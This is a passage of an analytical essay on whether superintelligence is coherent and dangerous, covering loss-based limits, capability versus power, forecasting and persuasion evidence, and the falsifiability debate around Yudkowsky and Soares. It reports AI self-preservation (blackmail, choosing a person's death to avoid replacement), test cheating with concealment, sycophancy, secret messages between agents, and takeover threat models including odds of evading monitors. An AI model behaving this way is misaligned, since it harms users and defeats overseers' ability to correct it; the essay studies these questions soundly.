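and lower is better. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms for each token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

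Training the same model more efficiently would let developers get around the computing limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but not a limit on perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the AI evaluator METR who makes a similar point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

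Theory also gives some support for ranking models by perplexity. AIXI consists of an ideal predictor and a planner that uses its predictions, and Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as a rough approximation of the predictor that is feasible to compute. But perplexity measures only prediction. Leike and Hutter's guarantees failed for planning and acting, and developers train much of a model's skill at these separately.

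Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the practical version of this objection. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss doesn't measure what the model gains at this stage. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index similar to Epoch's. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order for most practical purposes.

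His second objection is that developers can raise or lower the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company. A shared test text would make the levels comparable, as long as nobody trained on it.

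Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. He would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could set limits on the last two without deciding how intelligent its model is overall.

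## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Kaplan would rather limit the effects an AI can have than its intelligence, and most fears about superintelligence are also about its effects. People use the word "intelligence" for three things, and it is possible to have one without another: skill at cognitive tasks, the ability to reach goals in general, and actual power over events. A prisoner may be excellent at mathematics and still have little control over the conditions in their cell.

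### How an argument slides from skill to power

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a machine better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks would develop "cognitive superpowers", including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. He argued that it would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody on Earth could stop it.

One critic of the book objects that it uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, a single quantity that can grow, and skill at prediction and planning. In the first sense, a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, as in Good's argument. But explosive growth requires a quantity that grows faster as it gets larger, and a collection of separate skills may not be such a quantity. Bostrom also held that a superintelligence could have an absurd goal, such as filling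 the universe with paperclips. The critic finds this plausible for a machine that only predicts and plans, but such a machine might be bad at hacking or negotiating. A machine with the full range of human abilities would have the superpowers, but it could also reflect on its goals, and the critic doubts that it would keep absurd ones.

The doubt that a highly intelligent machine could have monstrous aims is weak, because people gifted in literature and philosophy have had them. An AI could also improve several abilities one after another, even if no single quantity underlies them. But even a machine with all the superpowers Bostrom describes would need something to use them on.

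As a toy model, suppose that each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its skill multiplied by its resources. A machine ten times as skilled as its opponents, with a thousandth of their resources, wins about 1% of the time. With the same intelligence but a tenth of their resources, it wins half the time. A clever enough machine may acquire resources as it goes, but whether it can depends on what people let it access.

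### Tools, institutions and human power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to rank species on a scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

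Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to catastrophe into two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and then powerful AI escapes human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that the first step can be blocked, so they try to ensure that a powerful machine won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable machines from gaining dangerous power. They propose ordinary engineering methods, such as giving a program access only to what its job requires and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect businesses to want such controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

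Their boldest claim is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They think chess is a misleading example because machines win at it through speed, which matters in few real tasks. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

That claim is hard to refute, because people who have the same AI can always match it, though they may end up contributing nothing. For years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a program together could beat the program alone. By about 2013, the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that people who must approve every decision an AI makes tend to start approving them without scrutiny.

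Speed also doesn't explain all of the machines' successes. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods did, and slow human reactions don't explain why the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a mathematician working with an AI proved it, which is the kind of team they have in mind. That answer would leave open how much longer such teams will need the mathematician.

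Machines can use tools too, including software and other AI systems, and they can hire people. Most leaders of nuclear powers could not design a bomb, but they can employ physicists who can, and an AI with money could do the same. People might also give an AI power without it having to seize any. Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated corporations as one plausible route to superintelligence, and suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, reducing the need for layers of management. If such companies earned more, shareholders would have a reason to hand over control. Governments have their own reasons, and the Pentagon has already sought unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for all lawful purposes.

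The AI Futures Project gives a different reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It thinks AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make every argument of the form "it can't possibly do this" irrelevant. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about what AI cannot do well. Their main proposal, to keep capable AI from having power, would not be refuted, because it already assumes that capabilities will keep growing. To answer that proposal, the AI Futures Project has to show that keeping AI from power would fail.

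Narayanan and Kapoor later restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that the risks arise when people deploy AI. However, companies use models internally before releasing them. For example, the OpenAI agents that exchanged secret messages were working inside the company.

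The distinction between capability and power is therefore sound, but it doesn't make superintelligence incoherent, because a machine could be better than everyone at every cognitive task even if it had no power.

### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, which is unusual in this debate. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that both tasks have high irreducible error, meaning error from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit.

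The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly runs contests between AI forecasting programs (bots) and its best human forecasters (Pros). In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros across six contests. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

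| Contest | Bot team's score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a *p*-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Either team could really be a few points better, but a gap like the one in mid-2025, for which *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% interval from −28.6 to −11.4, is very unlikely. The best individual forecasters are still human, as four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer contest. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

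A second test compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics, which suits machines. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. On this second kind, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time any AI had done so. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. On that scale, always answering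 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how those people would have done on the newer questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because a single AI has to match the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, as a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted. This makes the comparison a suitable test of a prediction about teams.

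Neither test shows AI clearly beating the best human teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. Their explanation, that people are already near the limit, looks shakier. It implies that bots should level off at about human accuracy, which they have only just reached. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) doubts that they will stop there. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now notes that the bots still have some fixable faults, such as being unable to read certain web pages, and that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Even if its accuracy levelled off, an AI that needed only half an hour to forecast as well as a team of experts would be useful to anyone who needed thousands of forecasts.

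Prediction markets give some evidence of where the limit lies. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for an event, which can be read as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 human and machine forecasters had beaten the price they were given, after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Either the price is close to the best possible forecast, or nobody in the test was good enough to improve on it. The profits reported to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* favour the second explanation. One founder told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A system can't keep making money like this unless prices are often wrong, but people whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about them.

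### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is harder to test because of the condition about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others had to decide whether to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so persuading them to donate is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

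In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate topics online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. However, the human debaters were untrained, and changing one's mind about a debate topic has no practical consequences.

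Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the condition in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). In their experiment with 1,242 participants, some took a quiz that paid for correct answers while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude about 68% of the time and the humans about 60%. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers earned less.

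This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though not decisively. The quiz takers acted against their interests, but only because Claude misled them about which answer was right, and the sums were small. The human persuaders had a motive but no special training. On the other hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. Critics also cite suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but they don't show that it is more persuasive than a skilled manipulator.

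### Where more intelligence stops helping

Some tasks have a ceiling, a point beyond which more intelligence brings no better result. Irreducible error is one kind of ceiling, but the clearest ones are in solved games. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can force a draw against any opponent. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in draughts also leads to a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat the program that plays perfectly.

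In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial measurement is off by *ε*, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for about

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ/*ε*),

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by less than a week, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 40 days. Genewein and colleagues count the finite precision of measurements among the limits on any superintelligence. But a limit on prediction is a weaker limit on control. A helmsman cannot predict the waves an hour ahead and can still hold a course, because each correction requires looking only a few seconds ahead.

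Reasoning also cannot replace data that nobody collected. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain this with surveys. If a fraction *q* of people answer, and *m* is the share of them who say yes, the share of the whole population who would say yes lies somewhere between

*mq* and *mq* + (1 − *q*).

The lower figure is correct if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and the upper one if they would all have said yes. The gap between the two is 1 − *q*, the share of people who didn't answer. Recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%. If 2% respond and 52% of them support a candidate, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate doesn't change the range. The same problem arises in medicine, since nobody can observe how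 a patient who took one drug would have done on another.

Only different data or an assumption can narrow the range. In practice, pollsters usually get within a few points of the result, because they make assumptions about the people who don't respond and have many past elections to check those assumptions against. The limit is therefore on what anyone can know without assumptions, and a better thinker might choose better assumptions. Dominitz and Manski think the core of intelligence is judging which possibilities are realistic, and they see no sign that the dominant kind of AI is on course to outdo people at it. Their judgement is about current methods, and even if they are right, a machine could still look for other data, such as tax records, or run an experiment.

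### Limits from physics and computation

Physics limits computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. If it had a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and each operation erased 10,000 bits, it would still erase bits at only about one 90,000th of that rate.

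Limits from computational complexity concern problems that take impractically long to solve by any known method as they grow. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

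The limits that Genewein and colleagues list did not depend on this hypothesis. They refer to the broader classes P, NP and PSPACE, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP, including 3-SAT, have no method whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of *n*. This is unproved but compatible with the refutation. However, the limit may be less severe than the hypothesis implied. If the time grew as 2^*n*, a problem with 1,000 variables would take about 10³⁰¹ steps in the worst case. If it grew as 2^√*n*, which is still too fast for the problem to be in P, the same problem would take about three billion steps, which a laptop could finish in seconds. The refutation guarantees only that the exponent can grow more slowly than *n*, so the real saving may be much smaller.

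These limits also concern finding exact answers in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that people often handle such problems with shortcuts and approximations, which a better thinker could improve. The same limits apply to human brains, and nothing suggests that brains are close to reaching them.

### Whether any ceiling is close to human ability

Forecasting elections is the best candidate for a task in which the highest possible performance is close to human ability. If the two are close, that weakens stories in which a superintelligence foresees years of politics and carries out a master plan. But a machine that adapts quickly may need little foresight. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and chance limits even a perfect planner to a 90% success rate on each. The whole plan succeeds only 12% of the time. If the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99%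 of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time.

Other routes to power show no sign of a nearby limit. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which an AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The AI also drafted repairs, so defenders can benefit from the same ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many AIs work together, but they stress that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

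A ceiling in election forecasting would therefore do little to hold back a machine that was far ahead in computer security or weapons research. Retrying is risky, though, because a failed step may alert people to the plan. If people monitoring the machine notice half of the failures and then shut it down, each step in the example succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about a third of the time.

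## Which premises are assumed and whether they can be tested

The claim that a far more intelligent machine would gain power over people is one step in a longer argument that superintelligence is dangerous. The argument's premises have very different kinds of support, so writing them out makes it easier to judge critics' common objection that the whole argument rests on assumptions nobody can test.

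### The argument in five premises

1. Minds are physical processes, so a machine could in principle do anything a brain does.
2. Human ability is not near the limit of what is possible.
3. If AI development continues, it will go far past human ability.
4. A system far past human ability would win the contests with people that matter, such as a struggle over whether to switch it off.
5. Such a system's aims need not match ours.

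If all five premises are true, people who keep developing AI could lose control of their future to a machine with different aims. The argument supports only "could", because the fifth premise is only that the machine's aims might differ from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a long summary, quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their conclusion requires a stronger fifth premise, that the machine's aims almost certainly would not match ours.

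| Premise | Main support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minds are physical | Assumption, backed by the success of physics and biology | A process in the brain that no computer could simulate |
| 2. There is room above us | Analogy with other abilities that evolution produced | Machines in many fields levelling off near the best humans |
| 3. AI will go far past us | Trend | A long halt in progress while spending and computing power keep growing |
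| 4. It would win | Definition, if "superintelligence" means a system able to defeat humanity; otherwise analogy | Highly capable systems repeatedly losing realistic contests to weaker ones or to people |
| 5, weak form. Its aims could differ | Definition of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are | AIs reliably abandoning bad goals as they become more capable, however people train them |
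| 5, strong form. Its aims almost certainly would differ | Analogy with evolution, and assumption | Training methods that keep giving AIs the intended aims as they grow more capable, even when they believe nobody is watching |

No theorem establishes any of these premises. The closest is the result that any general-purpose computer can in principle run any program that another can run. That result supports the first premise only if what a brain does is computation, an assumption that most scientists accept.

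The conclusion also cannot be more certain than the premises are together. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the first four, given the ones before it, and 50% sure of the strong fifth premise should be about 41% sure that all five are true. In a 2021 report that uses this form, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. A reply to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* recommends his report to readers who find Bostrom's book unclear. Critics can at least dispute an argument in this form one premise at a time.

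### Ceglowski's premises and Kelly's charge

In 2016 the programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk, *Superintelligence*, in which he listed six premises behind Bostrom's book:

- Thinking minds exist.
- Brains are ordinary, if very complicated, matter.
- Many other minds are possible, perhaps including much smarter ones.
- Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
- An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
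- It would want to improve itself.

The first two amount to premise 1 above, and Ceglowski thought most people would accept them. The third is close to premise 2. The last three describe an especially fast route to premise 3, which he disputed. He argued that a surgeon cannot find the part of their brain that is good at surgery, operate on it and become a better surgeon. He added that AI's successes came from putting enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which leaves a machine nothing obvious to adjust in itself. But instead of operating on itself, an AI can train a successor, as human researchers do. Premise 3 also doesn't depend on speed, since gradual improvement over fifty years would satisfy it.

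Ceglowski gave the believers an analogy for premise 2. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could run faster, but a motorcycle is faster, and evolution could never have produced one directly. He concluded that minds might be able to get twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out which. A machine twice as smart as a person, whatever that means exactly, might well lose to eight billion people, so premise 4 requires that intelligence can go far beyond human ability.

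In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, listed five assumptions behind fears of an AI takeover and wrote that there was no evidence for any of them. One was that intelligence can grow without limit. He argued that every physical quantity seems to be finite, so humans could already be at the maximum. He is right that nobody has evidence of unlimited intelligence, but the argument for a takeover risk requires only that the limit be well above us. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit were exactly at the human level, since a brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a data centre does not. This is an inference from what is known about evolution, not a measurement. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson and Lawrence, who suggest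 that the limit comes from the world's unpredictability, but that would hold back long-range forecasting much more than computer security.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such limits in one of their definitions of superintelligence: a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting or steering the world, at least where there is room to do substantially better than people. Noughts and crosses is therefore not a counterexample, since people can already play it perfectly. But the definition doesn't establish how many important problems have that room, so premise 2 still needs a separate argument.

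Kelly also challenged the assumption that people will build general-purpose AI. He expected engineering trade-offs to prevent it, because a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. This objection has weakened since 2017, because the same language models now write software, translate and work on mathematical proofs, often better than the specialised programs that came before them. Kelly could still point out that no single machine beats an average person at everything. But there is now a good deal of evidence for the assumption he said had none, which shows that even when a premise has no evidence yet, that can be a poor guide to whether it is true.

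Ceglowski answered premise 4 with examples involving animals. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into its carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus. These cases show that the more intelligent side can lose, but not how often it does. Australians later killed tens of thousands of emus after the government offered bounties, and people have driven many species extinct without trying to.

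Premise 5 in its weak form is nearly true by definition if intelligence means skill at predicting and steering. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car that ends up at a supermarket. That is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if they wanted the emergency room, however well they drove. Like the critic of Bostrom's book, Ceglowski doubts that a complex mind would have absurdly simple goals. He also recalls that the smartest person he ever met, a former roommate, spent his days smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate is a good counterexample to the idea that every intelligent being is ambitious, but not to premise 5, since other people probably wouldn't have chosen those aims for him.

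### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay directed at Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful version of Kelly's charge. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. They ask instead for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They call a theory of how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

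They don't find a suitable theory in the book. Its chapter on why AIs would end up with strange aims contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. The chapter relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. On this view, training will likewise produce AIs that want something other than what their developers rewarded.

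Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which contain very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, and that a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K., who commented on the essay line by line, objects that people raised in cultures that condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway.

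Adjusting an AI's parameters directly gives developers finer control over how it behaves during training. But an AI that wants to help and one that wants approval may behave identically there, so improving that behaviour doesn't by itself determine which one developers get. Which of the two a network tends to learn is an empirical question that can't be settled by analogy with evolution or child-rearing.

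### Six cases of bad behaviour

The website for the book does cite real systems. In If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail and left itself secret notes.
- In a scenario that Anthropic made up, nine out of ten models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced.
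- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in less obvious places.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases before a suicide or an attempt.

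Chatbots will readily say that encouraging a delusion is harmful, but some do it anyway, so knowing what is right evidently isn't enough to make them act on it. Some people argue that this behavior is what one would expect if AIs had strange drives that only usually coincide with being helpful, not if it were easy to make AIs nice.

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same list, arguing that the cases fit "human drives" better than alien ones because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a human being. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never anticipated, but hardly anyone has caught an AI plotting to kill everyone, the behaviour they say the book's theory would most naturally predict.

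The point about human drives is a reasonable objection to the word "alien", but it barely weakens premise 5, which requires only that the machine's aims differ from ours. S.K. remarks that if AIs have human drives, making them safe could be as hard as keeping a nation from embracing Nazism. A reader of the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thinks a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. Human-like aims would still be better than alien ones, since many people care at least a little about strangers.

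The lack of murderous plots is weak evidence. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so even a model with terrible aims would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares also call friendly conversation a noisy signal, because developers repeatedly trained the models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could just as easily suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of poisoning them. But people have long experience of colleagues who bring cookies, and nobody has trained those colleagues through millions of corrections to look generous. A better comparison is a job candidate who claims to be hard-working. The claim is true of many candidates, but nearly all make it, so it barely helps an interviewer identify the hard-working ones.

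The essay also calls the theory unfalsifiable while counting the rarity of misbehaviour and the absence of plots as evidence against it. These claims are in tension, because evidence can count against a theory only if the theory has testable consequences. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory fails its natural tests and that its defenders then deny it was ever committed to them. They do argue that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make models this capable behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said their views had been compatible with both. That is a reason to put less trust in the two men's judgement, but it is not evidence about how neural networks acquire aims.

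Their essay ends by comparing the book's method to theology, because it reasons at length about ultra-powerful beings that don't exist. They say that even someone who thinks the Earth is flat starts from an observation, though they misread it. S.K. replies that to reject the book's argument, one must show that such beings are impossible, that testing weaker systems will make it easy to give such beings the right aims, or that good aims carry over easily from weak systems to strong ones. This asks too much of a critic, who can reject the book's near-certainty as unjustified without showing that everything will be fine.

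Another reply on the Forum is that many of these arguments have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. For example, if a person can describe how an AI might deceive its trainers, a smarter AI might do it. Such reasoning can show that something is possible, but how likely it is depends on the premises, and further reasoning from the same premises doesn't make them better supported.

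### When neither forecast has been tested

Karl Popper, the philosopher who popularized falsifiability, held that a scientific theory must rule something out. The standard example is "All swans are white", which one black swan refutes. By contrast, no finite search can refute the claim that a non-white swan exists somewhere.

The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same form as "all swans are white." A single superintelligence built with current methods that left people alive would refute it. The claim is therefore falsifiable, but nobody can test it this way without risking the outcome it predicts. Barnett and colleagues want a test that comes earlier.

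Suppose Anna expects superintelligence to end in disaster and Ben expects it to go well, but both expect chatbots to be mostly helpful until then, with an occasional scandal. A year of mostly helpful chatbots tests neither forecast, so if Ben dismisses Anna's as unfalsifiable, she can dismiss his for the same reason. The same is true of any two forecasts that agree on everything anyone can observe so far. Some defenders of Anna's side go too far and conclude that falsifiability always works both ways. Waiting can never refute the claim that a superintelligence will exist someday, but a single superintelligence would refute the claim that none will ever exist.

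Forecasters disagree partly about how existing AIs behave, and experiments can provide evidence about that. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that AIs are very nice, if somewhat naive, and have stayed that way as they became smarter and developers applied more reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to stop being nice in strange or high-pressure situations. The OpenAI agents that exchanged secret messages are some evidence against the first view. They are weaker evidence against the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect problems to appear and developers to fix them.

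Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of treating one of two untested hypotheses as true until somebody proves the other. He had been arguing with two colleagues over whether people could build a superintelligence by 2100 if progress continued unhampered. The colleagues treated "It is too hard" like "All swans are white", as a claim to believe until someone found a counterexample, and dismissed evidence against it as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström pointed out that an opponent could equally assume that superintelligence is achievable until somebody identified an obstacle that no engineer could get around.

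The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this habit in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes. He wrote that nobody can foresee such distant futures, and that at some point one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull one away from long arguments about destruction. It is sensible to distrust long arguments, but if nobody can foresee the future, nobody can foresee that it will be safe. Popper's test also gives no reason to believe whichever hypothesis sounds more normal.

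Häggström's point is about the burden of proof, and it doesn't imply that two untested hypotheses are equally likely. Someone may have good reasons to start by giving a hypothesis a probability of 5% or 80%, such as the safety record of earlier technologies, and should give those reasons. A burden of proof can also make sense for decisions. Regulators require a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if they don't believe it is dangerous.

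### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they predict little about the years before superintelligence because "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints," a line quoted in *Book Review*. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* notes that an amateur can predict that a chess program will win without predicting its moves. Radioactive decay is a clearer example. Nobody can say when a particular atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

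Barnett objected to this defence before he wrote the essay. He argued that forecasters can usually predict the near future more easily than the distant future, and that exceptions need a justification. Chemists can predict where a reaction will settle because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. He has seen no comparable reason to expect AI development to settle into one particular outcome however people go about it, let alone for that outcome to be human extinction.

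This is a good objection. Physicists trust the law of radioactive decay because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and confidence in the chess program comes from thousands of earlier games. Theories that predict an endpoint usually also predict something we can observe earlier. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in March can say where to point a telescope in February.

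The defence works better for some premises than for others. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that if physics allows something, someone will eventually do it. That gives some support to premise 3, although physics also allows a city on the Moon, and nobody has built one. "Eventually" has no deadline, so no observation could refute this version of the premise. Adding a date, as Good did when he guessed 1978, makes it testable. The strong form of premise 5 lacks evidence like the thousands of chess games, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences.

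### How much an observation should change anyone's mind

Probability gives a more precise way to ask whether evidence tests a theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that training gives AIs dangerous aims according to one theory and good aims according to a rival, and that the two theories start out equally likely. Suppose also that this year's chatbots are nearly always helpful, and that the probability of observing this is 0.95 under the good-aims theory. If the probability is 0.9 under the dangerous-aims theory, because even an AI with bad aims would have learned to act helpful, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and the probability of the dangerous-aims theory falls from 50% to about 49%. If the observation instead had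 a probability of 0.3 under that theory, the ratio would be about 0.32 and the theory's probability would fall to 24%.

| Probability of the theory beforehand | Afterwards, if it gave the observation 0.9 | Afterwards, if it gave the observation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 74% |

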